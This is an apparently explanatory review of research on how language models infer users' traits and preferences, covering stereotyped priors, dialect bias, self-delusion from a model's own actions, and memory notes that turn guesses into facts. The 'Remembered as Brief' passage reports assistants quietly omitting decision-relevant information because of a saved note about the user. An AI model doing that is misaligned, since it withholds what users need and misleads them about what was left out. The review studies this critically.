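When a language model writes "this user is learning French" after one request for a French translation, it's hard to tell from the sentence which error produced it. Suppose 2% of users are learning French, and in a given month half of them ask for a French translation, as do 3% of other users. The probability that a user who asks is learning French is then about 25%. A model with a prior of 20% would arrive at 81%. A model with the right prior would arrive at roughly the same figure if it updated too strongly, by assuming that only one in 400 other users asks in a given month. A third model could arrive at the correct 25% but word its output badly and write the same sentence.

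The French example comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used Llama 3.3 70B to build profiles from people's conversations. Human annotators found that the share of problematic entries was 22 percentage points higher in profiles of real users than in profiles based on synthetic conversations, though agreement between the annotators was only modest. GPT-5.4 sorted 1,225 doubtful entries by cause, classing 53.9% as overgeneralized, 20.3% as lacking evidence, and 16.1% as mistaking the content of a task for facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience taken from a fictional cover letter.

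That last error is clearly a fault in the update, because the letter was hardly evidence about the user. The cause of the overgeneralized entries is ambiguous. Llama gave each entry a confidence score, and the procedure kept everything that scored at least 0.4, so a guess the model rated less likely than not could enter the profile as a plain statement. At least some of the overconfidence may therefore come from the profile's format. In a small test, sending flagged entries back for revision raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%, so many of these errors seem fixable.

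*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with even less evidence. Each model received three facts about an invented person, such as their job and a recent hobby, and completed six tasks. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether each claim about the person followed from the facts. On average, 41.6% of the claims did not, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. Most of these were inventions (31.1% of all claims), and the rest relied on stereotypes (10.5%).

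Much of this is due to the tasks. When the models described the person's home, 57.8% of their claims were unsupported, compared with 27.0% when they chose a birthday gift. Letters of recommendation contained many invented achievements but few stereotypes, as one would expect from the genre. The instructions also told the models to be "specific and personalized". When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer and explain why, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. "Incorrect" may be a slightly different standard from "unsupported", but the gap is so large that wording and genre are probably the main cause.

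The study can't show whether the models' priors were wrong. The judge marked a claim as unsupported even if it was true of the invented person, and nobody compared the claims with real base rates. If 70% of software engineers had modern apartments, "you probably have a modern apartment" would be a fair prediction and still count as a stereotype.

One result suggests that the models respond to evidence about the individual. Stereotyped claims made up 12.7% of all claims about people who fitted the stereotypes and 7.6% of those about people who defied them, such as a kindergarten teacher who lifts 500 pounds. To go further, researchers would need the probability each model assigns to each claim, and how often that claim is true of real people who share the same three facts.

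### Personality from web browsing

*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares personality scores inferred from Amazon browsing records with the self-ratings of 46 shoppers, who scored themselves from 1 to 5 on five traits. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each shopper's record, about 275 actions on average, into a description of the person and then into scores.

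| Method | Average error per trait |
|---|---|
| Always answer 3 | 1.022 |
| Scores from one description of the person | 0.945 |
| Published population averages | 0.836 |
| Seven descriptions, pulled towards the published averages | 0.762 |
| Actual average of these 46 people | 0.662 |

Reading someone's browsing history and scoring them directly was worse than ignoring the history and using published averages. The better method generates seven different personalities that could explain the same behaviour and combines their scores $s_h$ with the published average $\pi$:

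$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sum_h w_h s_h + \alpha \pi}{\sum_h w_h + \alpha}$$

The weights $w_h$ grow as the evidence gets stronger, and $\alpha$ grows as it gets weaker. This is shrinkage, as in the hierarchical models from marketing.

The direct scores had a correlation of −0.008 with people's own ratings. If scores contain no information about who is high and who is low, any spread in them only adds error, which suggests the model updated too strongly. A wrong starting point could also contribute by shifting everyone's score in the same direction. Separating the average error from the spread would show how much each problem contributes.

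The prior seems to matter a lot. Using the true average of these 46 people would have beaten the full method, although a developer couldn't know that average in advance. The method's correlation was only 0.103, with an interval that includes zero, so there is little evidence that it learned much about individuals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it captures population tendencies better than individual extremes. They also introduced the seven descriptions and the shrinkage together, so it isn't clear which reduced the error.

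### Asking models about strangers and groups

The most direct way to look for a wrong prior is to ask a model about people when it has almost no evidence about them. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models write profiles of people given only a name or a demographic label. GPT-4o mini described 499 of 500 people with male names as liberal.

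The study's effect sizes imply that only about a quarter of men in the reference data are liberal, fewer than are neutral, so "liberal" wouldn't be the best single guess for a man. The prior behind these profiles therefore looks wrong, at least for the task of inventing a person. The outputs can't show how wrong it is, because a model that always outputs its single best guess could produce the same profiles with only a slight lean toward "liberal" in its prior.

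Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, could measure the size of the error, because they had surveys of what American Democrats and Republicans believe. They describe a model's estimate of a group's average position as

$$\text{estimate} = (1+\gamma) \times \text{group's true average} - \gamma \times \text{other group's true average}$$

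If Republicans average 5 on a seven-point question and Democrats average 3, a $\gamma$ of 0 gives the accurate estimate of 5 for Republicans, and a $\gamma$ of 0.25 gives 5.5. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, tended to exaggerate real differences more than human respondents did. An assistant that learned a user's party would then start from an exaggerated prior about that person's opinions. The study can separate the accurate part of a stereotype from the exaggeration, but only for older models and group averages.

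### Names, dialect and topics of conversation

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, then asked about the writers. In some tests, the paired texts had the same meaning. The models, including GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often in a hypothetical murder case. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions.

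In a matched pair, any prior about writers in general applies to both texts and cancels out when we compare the odds, so the difference must come from what the model treats the dialect as evidence of. A trait such as laziness has no true frequency to compare with, so Hofmann and colleagues compared the models with recorded human stereotypes and found the closest match with those of the 1930s.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found that dialect bias persists in newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. The bias grew when the model rated both versions of a tweet together, and naming the dialect made it worse. The evidence a tweet gives about its author shouldn't depend on which other tweet is next to it, so some of the difference probably comes from how the question is asked.

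The topics a user mentions can also change how a model represents them. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated conversations between three small open models and users who each mentioned six foods, drinks, hobbies or traits. When these were stereotypically Asian, a probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% for neutral topics. When the models were asked directly about the user's race, their answers hardly changed.

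The 98.8% alone doesn't prove that the update was too strong. If each item were three times as common among Asian users as among others, and the items were independent, seeing six of them would correctly raise a 7% prior to 98%. Real tastes are correlated, so the right figure would be lower, but the study doesn't estimate it. The probe also outputs only its top prediction, without a probability.

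The conversations in which users stated their gender are better evidence of a faulty update, because a plain statement should outweigh any number of hobbies, whatever the prior. Llama 3.1 8B still assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time, as measured by the probe. This conclusion assumes that the probe, which was trained on explicit introductions, is also accurate on the rest of the conversation.

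*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating the possible faults. The study varied names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels across 14.8 million requests for health, legal and salary advice, and separately asked the models to guess the user's race. With no cue, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B nearly always answered "White", although "Unknown" was an option. GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". Llama and OLMo thus seem to have a strong default, but we can't tell from one-word answers whether they were 60% or 99% confident.

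OLMo never predicted that a user writing in African American English was Black, but its advice changed more with dialect than any other model's did. So a model can treat people differently without inferring their race, and correcting its prior about race wouldn't help in that case. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced racial differences in opposite directions. A study that uses only names or only dialect may therefore reveal more about that cue than about how the model treats a group.

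### When an accurate base rate is still objectionable

Even if every prior were accurate and every update correct, problems could remain. Wang and colleagues point out that accurate frequencies can coexist with harmful stereotypes, and that reproducing real distributions may not be desirable. The frequencies can themselves result from unfair treatment. Hofmann and colleagues cite evidence that speakers of African American English earn less than their peers who speak standard English. A model that used this fact to suggest a lower salary would be accurate about the average but would help preserve the pay gap. Tonneau and colleagues avoid the question of accuracy by including every legitimate reason for a difference in pay in their salary requests, so they count any remaining racial difference as bias.

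An accurate group prior also means that unusual members of the group must provide more evidence of their type. In the example with a majority and a minority, a majority user who makes two long choices gets a probability of 0.933 for type B, while a minority user who makes the same choices gets 0.331. A type B user from the majority typically needs one or two choices before type B becomes more likely, and one from the minority needs four or five. This is a minor nuisance when the choice is between long and short answers, but it would be much harder to defend if the model were deciding whose symptoms to take seriously.

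If the model ignores the group, it applies a prior that mostly reflects the majority to everyone, so this isn't neutral either. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how each policy affects the predictions, but not to decide which differences between people an assistant should be allowed to act on. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that assistants shouldn't infer identity from stereotypes alone, and that users should know about such inferences and control their use.

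More evidence about the individual makes the dispute less important. Suppose both people in the example also tell the assistant that they usually want full detail, as 95% of type B users and 5% of type A users would. Their probabilities of being type B become 0.996 and 0.904, and the gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.09.

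## When the model's own actions are part of the history

In the running example, the history contains only the user's choices. A deployed assistant's history also contains the assistant's own actions, such as the answers it sent and the products it offered. If the assistant learned from people who had information about their customers that it lacks, it can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the user.

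### Mistaking an offer for a clue

Suppose a company's human agents reply to each question with a short or a long answer, and the customer can keep it or switch to the other version. The agents see a file that gives the customer's type, and they always send short answers to type A and long ones to type B. As before, 80% of customers are type A. Whichever version comes first, type A customers end up with the long one 10% of the time and type B customers 70% of the time. The company's log records what the agent sent and what the customer ended up with, but not the file.

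A sequence model trained on this log correctly learns that a short answer from an agent means a type A customer, because no type B customer ever received one. The company then replaces the agents with the model, which has no access to the file. For a new customer, the model predicts that an agent would send a short answer with probability 0.8, and it acts by sampling from that prediction. If it samples a short answer, it treats that answer as if an agent had sent it and assigns probability 1 to type A. It now gives the customer a 0.1 probability of wanting the long version, although the right figure is still 0.22. If it had sampled a long answer, it would have assigned probability 1 to type B and predicted 0.7.

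*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error a self-delusion. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that one, so a model trained on the expert's record predicts a prize in whichever box it opens itself.

Testing the model on held-out logs wouldn't reveal the problem, because human agents wrote those logs and their offers were evidence. The optimality result holds for histories that the agents produced, but the deployed model produces different ones. Ortega and colleagues point out that the bias remains no matter how expressive the model is or how much data it has.

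### What the model should learn from its own move

Let $a$ be what the assistant sends first and $o$ the customer's response. In the log, both depend on the customer's type, so Bayes' rule includes a factor for each:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

When the model chooses $a$ without the file, it does so with some probability $Q(a)$ that is the same for every type. That factor cancels:

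$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = \frac{P(\theta)\,Q(a)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,Q(a)} = P(\theta)$$

The notation $do(a)$ comes from the theory of causation. It marks an *intervention*, an action that somebody set independently of its usual causes. *Conditioning* on the action, by contrast, treats it as something observed, which is right for a human agent's offer and wrong for the model's own. After the customer responds, the correct posterior is

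$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The action still appears in the last factor, because the meaning of a response can depend on what the assistant sent.

If the agents never make mistakes, the deluded model gives type B a probability of zero after sending a short answer, and nothing the customer does afterward can raise it. Suppose instead that the agents sent the matching answer only 95% of the time. The table shows the results for a customer who keeps receiving short answers and switches to the long version every time.

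| Short answers sent, each followed by a switch to long | Type B, own offers counted as evidence | Type B, only responses counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.084 | 0.636 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.988 |

Each short answer divides the odds of type B by 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05), and each switch multiplies them by only 7, so the model becomes more certain that the customer prefers short answers even though the customer keeps rejecting them.

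A real type B customer doesn't switch every time, and a model that imitates the agents also sends an occasional long answer. Given both facts, a model that has wrongly concluded that the customer is type A will tend to recover if the agents were right less than about 83% of the time. If they were right more often, it will tend to become more certain of its mistake, so logs from more skilful agents are riskier to train on.

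### Signs of the error in trained models

Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert who picks the best of five options 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best option pays off 75% of the time and the others 25%. If a model conditions on its own choices, picking an option multiplies the odds that it, rather than any given alternative, is the best one by 6. A failure only divides those odds by 3, so even a failed attempt doubles them. In two of the three 20-round runs they print, this model ended up mostly repeating a wrong option. The model that treated its choices as interventions was mostly choosing the best option by the end of all three.

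*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) varied the expert's error rate and the noise in the feedback on a similar task. Learning from logs worked in some settings and failed in others, with sharp boundaries between them. In one failing setting, the model picked one of five options at random and repeated it, so it was still right a fifth of the time after 2,000 steps. As in the customer example, learning from logs worked in more settings when the expert was less reliable.

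They also trained simulated robots to copy an expert that knew the required running speed. Robots that learned from recorded demonstrations performed worse when given their last five steps as input than when given no history. Developers of self-driving cars had noticed a similar pattern since at least 2006, in models that simply repeated their last steering or braking action.

The chess model that Karvonen studied made a related mistake when it took a computer's random moves as evidence of weak players.

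In a conversation, every word that a language model writes is an action. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected the order to tacos. But language models also repeat themselves for simpler reasons. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small language-model agents that repeat a command they have just seen fail, and cites earlier evidence that a sentence becomes more likely the more often it has appeared. A chatbot that sticks to its first guess about a user might be treating its own message as evidence or just copying it. A developer could test which by attributing the same message first to an agent who had seen the user's file and then to the model itself. The message should change the prediction of what the user will do only in the first version.

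### When logs are safe

If the agent in the logs knew nothing about the user beyond what the history shows, the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the same for every type, so conditioning on its actions and intervening on them give the same posterior. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) calls such histories *compliant*. They include histories whose actions were chosen at random or by any program that saw only the same history.

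Logs are also safe if the user's response reveals everything that the action revealed. If every customer stated their type after the first answer, it wouldn't matter what the model had inferred from its own answer.

The flight data qualify for one reason or the other, depending on which teacher Qiu and colleagues used. Their Bayesian assistant saw only the user's earlier choices, so its recommendations are compliant. The recommendations of their other teacher aren't, because it knew the user's preferences. But the user names the correct flight at the end of every round, and, as Tsvilodub and colleagues set out, that choice depends only on the flights and the user's preferences. This teacher always recommended the same flight the user named, so its recommendation adds no information once the user has replied, and the model makes its next recommendation only after that reply.

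This second teacher's recommendation always matches the user's choice, so a network could learn to read the user's preferences from either. Once the network makes its own recommendations, the two will sometimes differ, and a network that had learned to rely on the recommendation would treat its own mistake as the user's choice. This might explain some of the lower accuracy after training on true choices.

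Many ordinary logs aren't safe because they leave out information that shaped the actions they record. A doctor's advice reflects an examination that the transcript may not mention. If an earlier chatbot had access to a profile of each user and the developer deletes those profiles for privacy before training, the chatbot's replies still contain clues about the users, but the logs no longer show where those clues came from.

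### Repairing the training data

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called *counterfactual teaching*. The model answers a customer by sampling from its prediction of what an expert would send. An expert who can see the file then says what they would have sent, and the loss compares this with the model's prediction. The history keeps the answer the model actually sent.

In the customer example with perfect agents, suppose the model has just sent a short answer to a stranger. Experts asked what they would send next name the long answer for 20% of customers, the same share as before, so the model learns not to treat its own message as evidence about the customer. Among customers who then switch to the long version, the experts name the long answer for 63.6%, so the model learns to treat the customer's response as evidence.

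Swamy and colleagues prove that training a model on its own interactions can bring it up to the expert's average performance in the long run, provided that the history eventually reveals what the expert knew and the model can recover from early mistakes. In the robot tasks, this training avoided the sharp decline from adding history. But it requires an expert to be available while the model acts, and real customers would have to put up with the model's mistakes.

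*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests training on logs first and on the correct distribution afterwards, to reduce the data needed from the correct distribution. Most of the data goes into learning the structure of the task, such as the rules of a game or the grammar of a language, and the model can learn that from logs. Removing the delusion then takes comparatively little data.

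The problem is harder without an expert. If the model would have sent a different answer than the logged one, nobody knows how that customer would have responded, and another customer with a similar log may be of a different type. Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem in 2021 and concluded that any solution needs assumptions about the hidden variable. A 2026 review in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* describes several later methods, which differ mainly in what they assume the expert could see.

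The assumptions are easy to meet in the customer example because the response doesn't depend on which version came first. The developer could therefore delete the agents' answers and train on the customers' choices alone, or replace each agent's answer with one that a Bayesian assistant would have chosen from the history. Where responses do depend on what the agent sent, it would help to have the agents choose at random for a small share of customers and mark those cases in the log, since a random choice carries no information about the customer.

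### Choosing an action from the posterior

An assistant with the right posterior still has to decide what to do. After one long choice, type B has a probability of 0.636, so always sending the long answer would suit 63.6% of such users. The assistant could instead draw a type from the posterior and send whatever suits that type, which is called *Thompson sampling* or posterior sampling.

In this example, sampling would suit only 53.7% of users, and the assistant would learn nothing extra from it, because the user's response is equally informative whichever answer comes first. Sampling is useful when an assistant learns only about the options it tries. If it always recommended the restaurant that looked best so far, it might never discover that the user would prefer another.

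Lee and colleagues trained a network, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, to do this without calculating a posterior. Each training example contains a history $D$ of actions and rewards from a simulated task $\tau$, and a label giving the action that is actually best in that task. The network reads the history and predicts the label under log loss. By the same derivation as for a user's next choice, the best possible output is

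$$M(a \mid D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\,P(a \text{ is best in } \tau)$$

Sampling an action from this output is therefore equivalent to drawing a task from the posterior and taking the best action for that task. Lee and colleagues prove this for a network that fits its training distribution exactly, provided the histories are compliant. The expert's knowledge enters only through the label, so the network doesn't learn to treat past actions in the history as clues to the task.

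On tasks with five options and noisy rewards, the network matched Thompson sampling over 500 steps, though nobody had trained it to explore. In another test, where it had to find a hidden goal in a grid, it scored 61.5 when given histories of random movement that averaged 1.1.

Their theorem for tasks with many steps relies on the delusion by design. Within an episode, the network treats its own earlier actions as if an expert had taken them, which keeps it on a single guess about the task. When the episode ends, it drops that assumption and learns from what happened.

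### From simulated groups to real people

Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, applied the idea to individual preferences. Their Preference Pretrained Transformer shows a user two responses, adds the user's choice to its history, and adapts its next responses without changing its weights. They trained it on three simulated groups, each with its own ranking of four possible responses. A random policy that had no information about the groups generated the pairs in the training histories, so those histories were compliant.

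Over 15 turns, the network earned higher rewards than Personalized Soups, a method that trained a separate network for each of the three groups and searched 100 mixtures of those networks for the best match. It also did better for a user whose preferences mixed those of all three groups. But the study was a small proof of concept. Its test questions came from the training set, and it involved no large language model or real users.

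*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested its method on real people, using an explicit set of weights for each user. The 28 volunteers each chose between 15 pairs of answers, and the system learned their preferences from those choices. In 15 further comparisons, they preferred the personalized answer to GPT-4o's 67% of the time (95% confidence interval, 57% to 77%).

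*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) uses a sequence model to choose actions by filling in unobserved outcomes. Each rollout acts as one draw from the posterior, and the system picks the option that looks best in the completed record. In a synthetic test, the method almost exactly matched Thompson sampling with a correctly specified Bayesian model. It also ran on a news recommendation task built from real click data. The system has to discard the generated outcomes after each decision, or it will treat them as real evidence. Neither the news test nor the one with volunteers let a posterior-sampling model choose what real people saw and then learn from their live responses.

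Some newer systems write their beliefs down before acting. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model on the output of a Bayesian teacher. To recommend a film, the model writes down its estimates of eight preference weights and the score each candidate film gets under those weights, then names the film with the highest score. An overseer can check each step. But the written belief summarizes evidence already in the history, so a later step that treated it as new evidence would count the same choices twice.

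### Recommendations that shape later behaviour

Users also respond to what the assistant does. Suppose people keep whichever version arrives first out of habit 30% of the time and otherwise choose freely. If the assistant always sends the short answer first, a switch to the long one still multiplies the odds of type B by 7, but keeping the short one divides them by 1.8 instead of 3, since it may reflect habit. After one switch and two kept short answers, the correct probability of type B is 0.345. A model that treats all three as free choices gives 0.163.

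Sending the short answer first also distorts the population prior. Only 15.4% of new users will end up with the long answer, instead of 22%. If the log doesn't record which version came first, the next model will learn 15.4% as the rate at which people want long answers. It will keep sending short ones, and the new data will match its prediction, so log loss on held-out logs won't reveal the mistake. Sending the long answer first to a few randomly chosen users would reveal it, because 45.4% of them would end up with the long answer.

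*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes this loop in commercial recommender systems, whose output shapes the behaviour they are later trained on. It argues that an intervention that forces a system to take in fresh, informative data can correct its mistaken beliefs about users' preferences. Ortega and colleagues mention an extreme case for language models, in which a model's own text enters the next training corpus and learning from it only confirms the model's biases.

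A recommendation may also change what someone wants. A person who has only received short answers from a model might lose patience with long ones. If the model then predicts that they will choose short answers, it is right partly because its earlier behaviour helped form that preference.

### Guesses that come back as facts

An assistant with long-term memory can create a similar loop within one person's record. Suppose that after one long choice it assigns type B a probability of 0.636 and saves the note "prefers long answers". Suppose also that a later session still has the original choice and treats the note as the user's own statement, which 95% of type B users and 5% of type A users would make. The probability then rises to 0.971, even though the user has provided no new evidence.

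*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memories from ChatGPT records donated by 80 people. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which may be true but isn't what the person said. Most memories were better supported. A language model judged 77% to be direct statements or paraphrases and 9% to have weak support or none.

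Old memories may also shape new ones. On average, 70% of a memory's words appeared in the same conversation and its memories, and 84% did when Dash and colleagues added memories from past conversations to the comparison. This is weak evidence, because a longer text will share more words with almost anything.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests how a saved note about the user changes an assistant's answers when the question and the other saved facts stay the same. The note might say, for example, that detailed health or money information makes the user anxious. The paper reports that such notes can lead assistants to leave out information the user needs for a decision, without telling the user. If the note began as a wrong guess, the user has little chance of noticing.

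False claims can also persist as a system repeatedly rewrites its own memory, which *KEEPER* (2026) calls "self-consistency bias."

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured how such errors spread. Their agents answered questions using records retrieved from a store, added their answers to it, and never deleted anything. When 90% of the records were false at the start, most runs ended with the false records either heavily diluted or making up almost the entire store. In tests with real-world facts, models that retrieved only false records copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. A model usually knows nothing in advance about an individual user, so it may be especially likely to copy false notes about them. The experiments didn't involve user profiles, though, and a user can object to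 a false note.

The defences tested had mixed results. Accepting only records that passed a consistency check raised the share of false records to 99.3% for every model, because most of the records were already false. Checking against outside facts helped, but when the agents checked mattered more than how much. The same amount of checking left between 20% and 40% of runs with an almost entirely false store, depending on its timing, compared with 47% of control runs. Those rates come from few runs, but the ordering held in a larger set. Labelling each record with its source helped only if the label was a guide to whether the record was true.

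### Keeping guesses apart from evidence

A mark that separates inferences from statements probably meets that condition, since a guess about a user is more likely to be wrong than something the user said. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes facts extracted from a user's messages from conclusions drawn from those facts. *MemGuard* (2026) divides false memories into those with no basis in the conversation and those that stretch loosely related evidence too far. If "User likes Nirvana" turned out to be false, it would be the second kind.

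*Reglos* (2026) describes a memory system that links every stored item to the messages it came from and records whether it is the user's belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. The voice assistant in *Jarvis* (2026) has a stricter rule. It adds to a user's profile only lasting facts that users explicitly state about themselves or ask it to remember, and only an explicit correction can replace them. For example, it saves "I usually spend forty dollars" to the profile but applies "only sixty tonight" to a single task.

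The strict rule would prevent the Nirvana entry, but it also discards useful evidence. Switching to a long answer once correctly raises the probability of type B from 0.2 to 0.636, even though it isn't a stated preference. Saving the observation itself would be better, such as "switched to the long answer once, on a question about back pain". The system could then apply Bayes' rule to it in a later session and get 0.636 again, and a link to the original message would let the system count it only once.
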